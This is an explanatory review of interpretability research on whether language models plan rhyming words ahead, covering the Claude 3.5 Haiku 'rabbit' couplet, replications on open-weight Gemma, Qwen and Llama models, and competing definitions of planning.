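# Testing whether open-weight language models plan words ahead

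## How a language model could hold a word before writing it

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers who test whether it plans words ahead ask whether its internal activity represents a particular later word before the model writes that word, and whether the representation affects what it writes. Rhyming couplets are the usual test case because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to lead up to it sensibly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the rhyming word before it starts the line that ends in it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. Outsiders have therefore tested the claim on open-weight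 models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose internal activity anyone can record and alter.

### Why next-token training leaves room for later words

Models handle text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the text already exists, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the token that came next.

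A model trained to predict the next token can also learn to hold information that is useful only for later tokens, because the loss at a later position depends partly on what the model computed at earlier positions. If some activity at a line break would help to predict "rabbit" seven words later, the error at "rabbit" sends a training signal back to the computation at the line break.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) described two ways a model could come to compute information that helps with later tokens. In pre-caching, the training signal from later tokens leads the model to compute something that doesn't help with the current one. In breadcrumbs, the computation that best serves the current token happens to help with later ones too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which they blocked the signal from each position's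 loss to earlier positions. On an artificial task that rewarded computing sine values in advance, an ordinary model reached an error of 0.003 in one setting and a myopic model 1.03, slightly better than the 1.26 that comes from always answering zero. The difference was much smaller on English text. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 for ordinary training and 3.40 for myopic training, against 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier tokens. Breadcrumbs therefore accounted for most of the benefit of context in that small model, though pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 2.8 billion parameters.

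Seemingly useless information can also arise because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. A computation that training favours because it helps at one position will also run at positions where it does not help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They also tested which parts of the activity in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in the rhyme experiments, let a simple linear predictor guess tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The parts that mattered mainly for the immediate next token contributed more than the parts that looked pre-cached. That result concerns ordinary text, not verse, but it is a reason for caution, because a future word can be predicted from a model's activity even if the model has not stored it for later use.

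### A couplet inside a transformer

Transformers are the design behind all the models discussed here. The couplet that Lindsey and colleagues made famous starts from this prompt:

> A rhyming couplet:
> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The cue word is the last word of the first line, here "it", although the rhyme is really with "grab it".

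The model first splits the prompt into tokens and gives each a position. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) points out that the split at the end of a line affects how far the cue word is from the newline token. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat the comma and the line break as one token, so the cue word comes directly before the newline token. Gemma 3 keeps the comma as a separate token, so the cue word is two positions before the newline token.

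Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (5,376 of them in Gemma 3 27B). This vector is the start of the position's residual stream, and every layer of the model adds to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to the vector $x_t$ at position $t$:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

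$$x_t^{\text{next}} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

The first equation describes attention. A layer has many attention heads. Each head assigns weights, called its attention pattern, to the current position and all earlier ones, then brings over information in proportion to those weights. The second equation describes the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position using only that vector. Any information at "starving" about the sound of "grab it" must therefore have come through attention, which never moves information from later positions to earlier ones.

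After the last layer (the 62nd in Gemma 3 27B), the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. When the prompt ends at the line break, that token is "His". After the model produces "His", attention heads at every later position can still use what each layer computed at the line break.

### Two routes to the rhyme

Suppose the model chooses a word at the line break. In some middle layer, a head at the newline position would copy the sound of the cue word. Feed-forward layers at the same position would combine this sound with the mention of a carrot to produce candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit". Heads at "hunger", "like" and "starving" would then retrieve those candidates from the newline. These heads would have to be in still later layers, because a head can only copy what earlier layers have computed. The model could then write words that suit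 the ending, such as "like a starving", which leads naturally to "rabbit" but hardly at all to "habit".

Alternatively, the model holds no rhyming word when it starts the line. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" because that follows plausibly from the carrot. An attention head retrieves the cue word's sound only at "starving", when a rhyme is due. The model combines that sound with the sense of the line so far, which makes "rabbit" the most likely next word. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) calls this pure improvisation, meaning that the model chooses the word only when it has to produce it.

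Both routes produce the same couplet, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. Changing the cue word doesn't either, because both routes start from it. Changing the model's activity at the newline can distinguish them. This should alter the rhyme if the model holds a planned word there and later positions rely on it, but should have little effect if the model rereads the cue word instead.

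A real model may fit neither description exactly. An attention head can attend to the cue word at every word of the second line, not just the last, so the rhyme sound could influence the whole line without anything being stored at the newline. A model might also hold only the sound of the rhyme, not a specific word, and choose between "light" and "kite" at the end of the line. Formal definitions of planning distinguish these cases by whether an earlier representation causes the ending and whether it also influences the words leading up to the ending.

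### Reading the activity and changing it

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes the vector $h$ from one layer and position and predicts, for example, the rhyming word. Ma and Rui's probes compute $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, with the weights $W$ and $b$ trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on another 200. A successful probe shows that $h$ contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's future tokens very well, but nobody would say the model was planning.

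Activation patching tests directly whether the model uses the information in a vector. Ma and Rui take two prompts that differ in the cue word, one ending "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other "She felt a sudden sense of fear,". They record the vector at a chosen layer and position in the "fear" run, put it in the same place in the "fright" run, and check whether the second line now rhymes with "fear". As controls, they insert a vector of zeros, or one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, at the cue word, and the rhyme almost never switches. A successful patch shows that the vector at that layer and position can determine the rhyme, but not which part of the vector is responsible. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the vector at the newline has the same influence in an unpatched run.

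Steering adds something to the vector instead of replacing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, average a model's activity over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference at a single token of a new "sick" prompt:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

The factor of 1.5 makes the push somewhat stronger than the natural difference, and Maar and colleagues found that this gave more consistent effects. If the couplet then ends in an "-ain" word, a change at that token is enough to redirect the rhyme. This would not show that the model relies on the same token without the push, because a strong enough push can make the model use a path it does not normally use.

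Ablation instead removes part of the model, usually by setting it to zero. If the rhyme then fails, the model apparently relied on that part, though the removal may have done general damage instead. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly chosen components sometimes hurt performance too. If the rhyme survives, another part of the model may be carrying the same information.

None of these methods puts a name to what a vector contains unless the researcher guessed it beforehand. Looking at single neurons does not help much, since one neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a dictionary that re-describes the activity in terms of features, directions that each tend to stand for one concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of verse. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the common form as

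$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is a list of feature strengths, often 32 or more times as long as $h$. Training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero for any given token. Each feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes to the model. People label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and the output words it makes more likely.

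In a sparse autoencoder, the target $\tilde{h}'$ is the input vector itself. The autoencoder can reveal concepts in that vector that nobody thought to look for, but not how the model computed them. A missing feature is only weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the dictionary may have failed to learn it.

A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for that layer. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of several later layers. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Transcoders can show how one feature feeds another in the stand-in, but the original layer may work differently. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give addition as an example in a joint review of circuit research published on the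 website Neuronpedia. There is evidence that transformers add numbers using a helix-like representation, but transcoders break this up into what looks like a table of memorised sums.

Features also make steering more specific. In feature injection, an experimenter adds the direction of one feature, such as the one for "green", instead of an average difference between two groups of lines, and checks whether the line ends in "green". This method has the same weakness as other steering, and the feature may also be mislabeled.

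An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with transcoder features. For two features at the same position, the contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the match between the direction it writes and the direction the later one responds to. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. A graph can suggest that features for "it" sounds activated a "rabbit" feature at the newline, which then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. It cannot confirm that the original model works this way, so Lindsey and colleagues treat graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the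 prompts they tried.

For rhymes, the most important limitation of attribution graphs is that they hold attention patterns fixed. They take the weights that each head produced on the prompt as given and do not explain them. This makes the connection strengths exact, but as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues note, the graphs often miss features whose role is to direct attention. A graph can trace the sound that a head brought from the cue word to the end of the second line without showing why the head attended to the cue word at that moment. If a model improvises its rhymes, that omission is a large part of the mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features, but the standard graphs do not do this.

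### The open models

The rhyme experiments use three families of open-weight models: Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba and Llama from Meta. A model's size is its number of parameters, given in billions (B).

| Study | Models | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 23 models from 1B to 32B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B |
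| | Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| | Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B; 32B for behaviour only |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 2B; 1B; 0.6B and 1.7B |

Most of these models come in two versions. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good responses so that it does what a user asks. The difference affects the experiments because a model that does not rhyme has no rhyme plan to find. Maar and colleagues tested both versions wherever both were available, and found that tuned models rhyme better than base models and that larger models generally rhyme more consistently than smaller ones. The small base models in Jacopin's experiments produced no rhymes from bare prompts, but rhymed up to 78% of the time when the prompt was a nearly finished four-line poem.

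## The rhyme-planning result in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the work. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When they altered those features, the line changed.

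Their result contains four claims that other researchers can test separately:

1. The model represents a rhyming word before it starts the line.
2. This representation causes the line to end in that word.
3. It also influences the words in between, so that they lead up to the ending.
4. It sits at the newline token.

A model could represent "rabbit" early and never use it, or use it only to choose the last word and not the middle of the line. A model that does choose the middle of the line to lead to "rabbit" could represent the word somewhere other than the newline, for instance on the cue word or across several tokens.

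### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The team built an attribution graph backwards from the output "rabbit". Features active on the cue word "it" fed features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn fed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Those candidate-word features then contributed to features on the last token before the rhyme that make the model output "rabbit". The full graph also had features for sounds earlier in the word, such as the "ab" in "grab", which fits with both candidates rhyming with "grab it" and not only "it".

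At least some of these planned-word features are also active outside poetry. The "green" feature that the team used in later experiments responds to the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled. At the end of the carrot line, neither "rabbit" nor "habit" has appeared, so their features cannot be reacting to the words themselves. The mention of a carrot might be enough to activate the "rabbit" feature, regardless of rhyme. But carrots have nothing to do with habits, so the "habit" feature is probably active because of the rhyme.

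Lindsey and colleagues treat the presence of two candidates as a sign of planning. They argue that because the model holds several alternatives, and pushing it towards one changes what it writes, it is not simply predicting its own output. The graph alone could not show that pushing the model has this effect, so they intervened on the model.

### Changing the last word

The team made all the interventions on the ending at the newline. In some runs they suppressed the features for the planned words or for the rhyme sound, and in others they injected features for different words and sounds. They first kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and measured how the probability of the last token changed, and found a strong effect. They then let the model write the whole second line and drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending came up.

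When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", ending the line with its other candidate. When they injected "green", it wrote "freeing it from the garden's green".

The result is more informative because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model normally improvised, the sound of "grab it" should have led it back to "rabbit" or "habit", but the line ended with "green". How much this proves depends on the steering strength, which, as Jacopin points out, the team did not report numerically for the poems. In an experiment on antonyms in the same paper, they had to set the injected features to six times their natural activation. Steering that strong might override a rhyme signal that would otherwise decide the ending.

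Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of what the model does without intervention, because it acts on a feature that was already present. However, the team usually suppresses a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, so this both removes "rabbit" and pushes the model away from it.

The interventions are also partly circular, which limits which results count as confirmation. The team held activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, then let the rest of the model run. Features before that layer changed as the graph predicted, whatever the unaltered model would have done. Only effects on later layers and the output could therefore test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on what the model writes as the most important test, and the interventions passed it by changing the line endings. They also chose their feature labels and groupings before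 measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

### The words on the way to the rhyme

If the planned word affected only the last token, the rest of the line would suit it only with some luck. The team therefore built another attribution graph, working backwards from "like", three words before the rhyme. The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted a group of comparison features, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". On this reading, the model wrote a comparison because that is a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit.

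Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this transition to one that suited "habit", with "a powerful" replacing "like a starving" in the finished line.

Some of the rewritten lines could reflect a change of topic rather than a planned ending. Adding a "rabbit" feature might make the model write about rabbits in general, and a line about rabbits is more likely to end in "rabbit" even without a plan. This could explain a line from another of the team's poems, about boxes of books, in which the injection made pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". It explains the "green" lines less well. The world in a rain poem became "wet and green", and a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green". The second makes little sense as a line about greenery, and both end in the injected word, although a change of topic could have put "green" anywhere in the line.

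### The position sweep

To locate the plan, the team steered negatively on "rabbit" and "habit" and positively on "green" at each token in turn, then measured the probability of a different final token. Only steering at the newline had an effect.

They also noted that the planned-word features were active nowhere else. This was unusual, since in many of their other examples the same feature was active on several neighbouring tokens. Other tokens had no "rabbit" activity to remove, so suppressing it there would be expected to have no effect. Injecting "green" is a more informative test of location, because the team could add it at any token and it worked at only one.

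Jacopin distinguishes the claim that steering works at a single position from the claim that this position is the newline rather than the one next to the rhyming word. The distinction matters because a model that improvises could also show a sharp effect at one position, the token just before the rhyme, where it selects the rhyme. The sweep is evidence of planning because the effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku came several words earlier.

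In the sweep, the team moved features for whole words from token to token, but they reported no comparable test of the rhyme sound on the cue word. At the end of the second line, the model might still take some of the rhyme directly from the cue word. The attribution graph cannot rule this out because it holds attention patterns fixed. Patching the cue word and the newline separately, at different layers, would test for this.

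### How often the model planned

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. If the team tried each word once per poem, that would be 35 successes out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

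The scoring may also have been somewhat loose. One of the successes printed for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The count may have been generous, or the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word. The difference matters because a plan for "rabbit" helps the line rhyme with "grab it" only if it preserves the word's sound.

The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a planned word that researchers have inserted, not the share of poems in which Claude plans. The model could follow an inserted word even in a poem for which it had formed no plan. A footnote in the paper gives a better indication of how often the model plans without intervention. The team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. In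 the first case the model might plan nearly every rhyme, and in the second it would improvise about half of them. The paper does not settle which explanation is right or give the number of poems investigated.

In an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin noted that the original work reports how often steering succeeded, but not how often the newline was the best position for steering in the sweep. The claim about location therefore rests on far fewer examples than the claim about the ending.

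### What outsiders could not check

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in particular cases, and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". They focused on prompts where their tools gave clear results. This is a reasonable way to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but it gives little idea of how common or important planning is.

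The features came from a private 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. Researchers outside Anthropic had neither the transcoder nor the model itself, so they could not rerun the interventions, vary their strength or try other couplets. Jacopin said the finding would remain a single-lab observation until others reproduced it on independently trained models with their own tools.

Dictionary size also makes comparison difficult. The larger of the two dictionaries Jacopin used for Gemma 2 2B had about 2.5 million features. Failing to find a planned-word feature in an open model is therefore even harder to interpret than Lindsey and colleagues' failure to find one in half of the poems.

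### Rhymes in newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since studied couplets again with methods that do not depend on the original dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on newer Claude models, estimates a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Adding to that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token immediately or later. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night," the direction for "fight" stood out at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

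The researchers then exchanged the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions. The ending changed to "light", and the word before it changed from "coming" to "morning". Unlike "green" in the carrot couplet, "light" is a proper rhyme, so the model could follow the new ending without breaking the verse form. The example supports the claim that a planned word shapes the words before it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers made the exchange at every token. "Morning" often goes with "light", so a stronger "light" direction at the token where the model chose "morning" might have been enough to produce that word. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the plan was stored at the newline.

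Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) revisited the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method trains one copy of the model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The description at the newline repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can be wrong (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026), and this one also contained an invented phrase about a white jacket, so the team tested whether the rabbit part affected the rhyme.

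They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and carrots became cheese. They rebuilt a vector from each version, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the model's own vector $h$ at the newline:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the push as a fraction of the length of $h$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model no longer ended the line in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at only about half, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

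They also tried replacing the newline vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This is valuable support for the original result because it doesn't rely on the 30-million-feature dictionary or exaggerated steering. However, it is not independent, because several of the same researchers worked on both papers.

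Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the steering may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan matters most at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the rebuilt vector is too inaccurate. Possibly, strong steering at the newline can change the rhyme even though the newline does not normally decide it, since the steering that worked added a vector at least half as long as the original. Whatever the explanation, the evidence that the plan is at the newline is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for Opus 4.6, although both models complete the couplet with the same line.

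## What separates planning from improvisation

In the carrot experiments, a "rabbit" feature was active at the line break, and changing it altered both the ending and the words before it. Researchers studying open models had to decide how much of this a model must do to count as planning. Four teams wrote definitions that differ enough that the same model can be planning under one and improvising under another.

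### Why a readable word is not a plan

Much of the earlier work on planning in language models trained a probe to read a future word or topic from a model's activity, and took success as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen reject this standard, using the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. To write "4", the model has to represent that the last number was 2. A probe trained on that representation can itself learn that 6 comes two places after 2, and so predict "6" correctly even if nothing in the model represents 6 yet.

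The same problem affects measures that use no probe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the activity before a model's last layer into a short code and estimates how much information the code shares with tokens several places ahead. If this stays well above zero at long distances, the paper concludes that the computation is not limited to the next token. A counting model that started from a different number each time would also score high, because its current number determines all the later ones.

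Hanna and Ameisen's other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. The early representation then affects the output, rather than merely being readable. But a model can write "is" without representing the capital's name, so the early "Austin" probably plays no part in producing "is". The model has looked up the answer early without using it to choose the words that lead to it.

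Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an experiment in which Dong and colleagues had treated a probe's success as planning, to test how far a successful probe can mislead. Models read the first sentence of a short story and had to write a second that introduced a new animal. The probe, a small neural network, used the activity at the prompt's last token to predict which of the four most common animals the model would name. Its F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer of Llama 3 8B and about 0.6 for Qwen3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activity at that token, in all layers at once, with activity from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one.

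This does not rule out a plan stored across several tokens, since the patch left the earlier tokens unchanged. Another reason Hanna and Ameisen doubt there was a plan is that the words before the animal were generic. One continuation included "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives could describe many other animals.

A future word can also be readable because of the breadcrumbs that Wu and colleagues described. At the line break in the carrot couplet, a representation of food and hunger would help the model to begin "His hunger". It would also make "rabbit" easier for a probe to guess. Wu and colleagues measure the alternative, pre-caching, by the "myopia gap":

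$$\text{gap} = \min_{\text{myopic}} \ell \;-\; \min_{\text{all}} \ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss summed over all positions. A small gap means a model can do almost as well without preparing anything for later tokens. But the gap describes a model design and a dataset, and Wu and colleagues point out that it reveals little about any particular trained model.

Interventions do not distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching either, because later positions can use a breadcrumb, so removing one can change the ending of the line. The distinction concerns why training produced a representation, whereas most of the definitions below concern what the representation does. A "rabbit" feature that helps to choose the very next word could therefore be a breadcrumb and still count as planning. The clearest case of pre-caching is a feature that is not used until the last word, but two of the four teams would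 not call it planning.

### Four definitions

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a "goal token" at a later one. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. They call planning successful if the representation causally affects whether the goal token appears and the tokens in between make the goal token more likely. This planning is implicit, meaning that it happens in the model's hidden activity and not in a plan the model writes out.

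Hanna and Ameisen use the same two terms but define both causally. In forward planning, a model given $n$ input tokens has a representation that causes it to output a particular token or concept $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to write a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning one that $t$ fits. They speak of latent planning only where both conditions hold. A representation that a probe can read but that has no effect could be forward planning for Maar and colleagues, though not successful planning. For Hanna and Ameisen, it would be neither.

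*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning at the level of single features from a sparse autoencoder. If the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$, a feature has to pass two tests to count as planning for $y_m$.

The first is future-token encoding. Let $d_f$ be the direction that feature $f$ writes to the model, and $W_U$ the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token. The feature passes if $y_m$ is among the $K$ highest-scoring tokens in $W_U d_f$.

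The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract the feature's direction from the residual stream at a position before $y_n$,

$$h' = h - \alpha\, d_f,$$

and let the model write the rest again. Three things must happen: $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ no longer appears.

Features that do not pass both tests fall into other classes:

- Improvisation: the feature encodes the future token but affects the output only at the position just before that token.
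- Neither: the feature encodes no future token. It may still matter for grammar or formatting.
- Can't say: the future token already appears in the prompt, so the feature may only be tracking a word the model has read, or the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues say these criteria depend on working assumptions, including that a feature with $y_m$ among its top tokens is about $y_m$. They found features that passed both tests even though only one of their top ten tokens was related to the task.

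Ma and Rui define two kinds of location in the model rather than a planning process. A layer and position hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the rhyming word there substantially better than at other positions. The location is a causally active planning site if inserting the vector from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Neither definition involves the words in the middle of the line. The prompts in the patching experiments supply the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model generates only the rest.

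### The carrot couplet under each definition

| Definition | What the carrot couplet would have to show | Is a stored rhyme sound enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues: successful planning | Changing the activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the new middle words make the new rhyme more likely | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen: latent planning | An early representation causes the "rabbit" ending and also causes words that suit it, such as "like a starving" | Yes, if the rhyme counts as a concept |
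| Nainani and colleagues: planning | A feature with "rabbit" among its top tokens is active early, and subtracting it changes the next word, changes a later middle word and removes "rabbit" | Only if "rabbit" is among the feature's top tokens |
| Ma and Rui: planning-compatible representation | A probe reads the rhyming word much better at the newline than at later positions | Yes |
| Ma and Rui: causally active planning site | Inserting the newline vector from a couplet with another rhyme changes the ending to that rhyme | Yes |

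A model could store "rabbit" at the newline, write "His hunger was like a starving" without using it, and then retrieve it for the last word. Ma and Rui would find a causally active planning site in this model. Maar and colleagues would find forward planning but not successful planning, and Hanna and Ameisen would find that it meets only the first of their two conditions. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would label the feature improvisation, because it affects "rabbit" but no word before it, even though improvisation usually means the opposite of selecting a rhyme before starting the line.

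Studies of Qwen3 14B have already produced this kind of disagreement. Maar and colleagues report evidence of successful backward planning in all 23 of their models, including Qwen3 14B. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B planned its rhymes forward but showed no strong backward planning. Ma and Rui could redirect its rhymes by patching the cue word but hardly ever by patching the newline. These results are compatible because each team tested for something different. Whether Qwen3 14B plans its rhymes depends on whether planning requires the middle words to lead up to the rhyme, and on whether it requires the rhyme to be stored somewhere other than on the cue word.

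### Changed middle words: preparation or disruption

If an intervention changes the middle of the line as well as the end, the model may have been preparing for the rhyme. But the intervention may just have changed a word near the start, which can change the rest of the line so that it no longer ends in "rabbit".

Precursor influence is vulnerable to this problem. It requires the middle words to change and the planned word to disappear, but it doesn't require the new words to lead up to anything. The "can't say" class removes cases where the output collapses, but a fluent line on another subject would pass. Future-token encoding helps somewhat, because the feature has to point to the same word that disappeared.

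One check compares the change with the model's ordinary variability. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens a line shared with the original before diverging. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, steering towards a new rhyme made lines diverge sooner than random sampling did. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering had no more effect than sampling. Steering therefore changed the larger models' middle words, but earlier divergence alone does not show that the new words suited the new rhyme.

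To tell planning from improvisation, researchers have to test the middle words separately from the plan. Maar and colleagues delete the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model has nothing to indicate that the line should rhyme with "brick". If it still writes "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words themselves make that rhyme more likely. They estimate chance from how often other rhyme families turn up.

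This test cannot easily separate rhyme from subject. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line about darkness may end naturally in "light" without any plan. Maar and colleagues partly address this by also steering the model. They keep the first lines, push the model towards another rhyme and check whether the word it generates in place of the deleted one fits the new rhyme. The first line's subject then no longer favours the right answer. The steering vector could still carry some subject matter, since it comes from lines that end in the target rhyme.

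Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and compare the original second line with the one that the model wrote under steering. They remove the last word from each and have the model complete both while they steer it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when it wrote the steered line, it should find the rhyme more often there. It found the rhyme about equally often in both. This is evidence against backward planning, but the test may miss weak preparation, because steering the last word towards the rhyme could hide a small difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues' test does not steer the last word, which may be one reason why they found preparation where Hanna and Ameisen did not.

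An intervention can also change the last word of a line indirectly, by changing the words before it. If it changes "like a starving" to "a powerful", the new words alone might lead the model to write "habit", without any stored word. Lindsey and colleagues controlled for this in Claude by holding the line fixed up to "starving" and showing that the probability of the last word still changed. Maar and colleagues used the reverse control in a counting task where the model must write "is" or "are" before a number. Steering sometimes changed both the verb and the number. Typing "is" into the prompt without steering never changed the number, so the verb had not caused the change.

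### Whether a rhyme sound counts as a planned word

Lindsey and colleagues reported features for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit". Most work on open models looks for a representation of the rhyme family, which is less specific. Maar and colleagues' definition explicitly allows this, since it covers any "properties" of the goal token. Hanna and Ameisen treat features for sounds such as "-ayed" as the most likely planning features in couplets. Under Nainani and colleagues' definition, however strongly a feature controls the rhyme, it belongs under "neither" if its top tokens are fragments of sound, because it encodes no future word.

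Representing a rhyme sound could reasonably count as planning, because a poet who knows that the next line must end in "-ight" has already narrowed the choice to a few dozen words and can steer the line towards one of them. But an improvising model also needs to keep the sound of the cue word it has just read. When the model reads "grab it", a representation of "-abit" at that position may only record how the words are pronounced.

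Ma and Rui's patches show that a causal effect at the cue word is weak evidence of planning. In one example, they replaced the vector for "dark" with the vector for "night" at the earliest layer, and the line ended in "a strange and eerie light". At that layer, the patch is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The cue word meets the definition of a causally active planning site, but a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would respond in the same way. A sound stored at the newline would be stronger evidence, because the newline has no pronunciation of its own. But Ma and Rui note that attention may have carried the sound there from the cue word without any later computation using it.

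The difference between a sound and a word matters most for backward planning. A model that represents only the rhyme sound can avoid wording that leaves no room for a rhyme, but that sound alone wouldn't lead it to choose "like a starving", which suits "rabbit" and not "habit". Researchers can test whether a model has planned a specific word by trying to replace it with another from the same rhyme family, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed "rabbit" and got "habit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the newline, the probability of the chosen word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhyme families.

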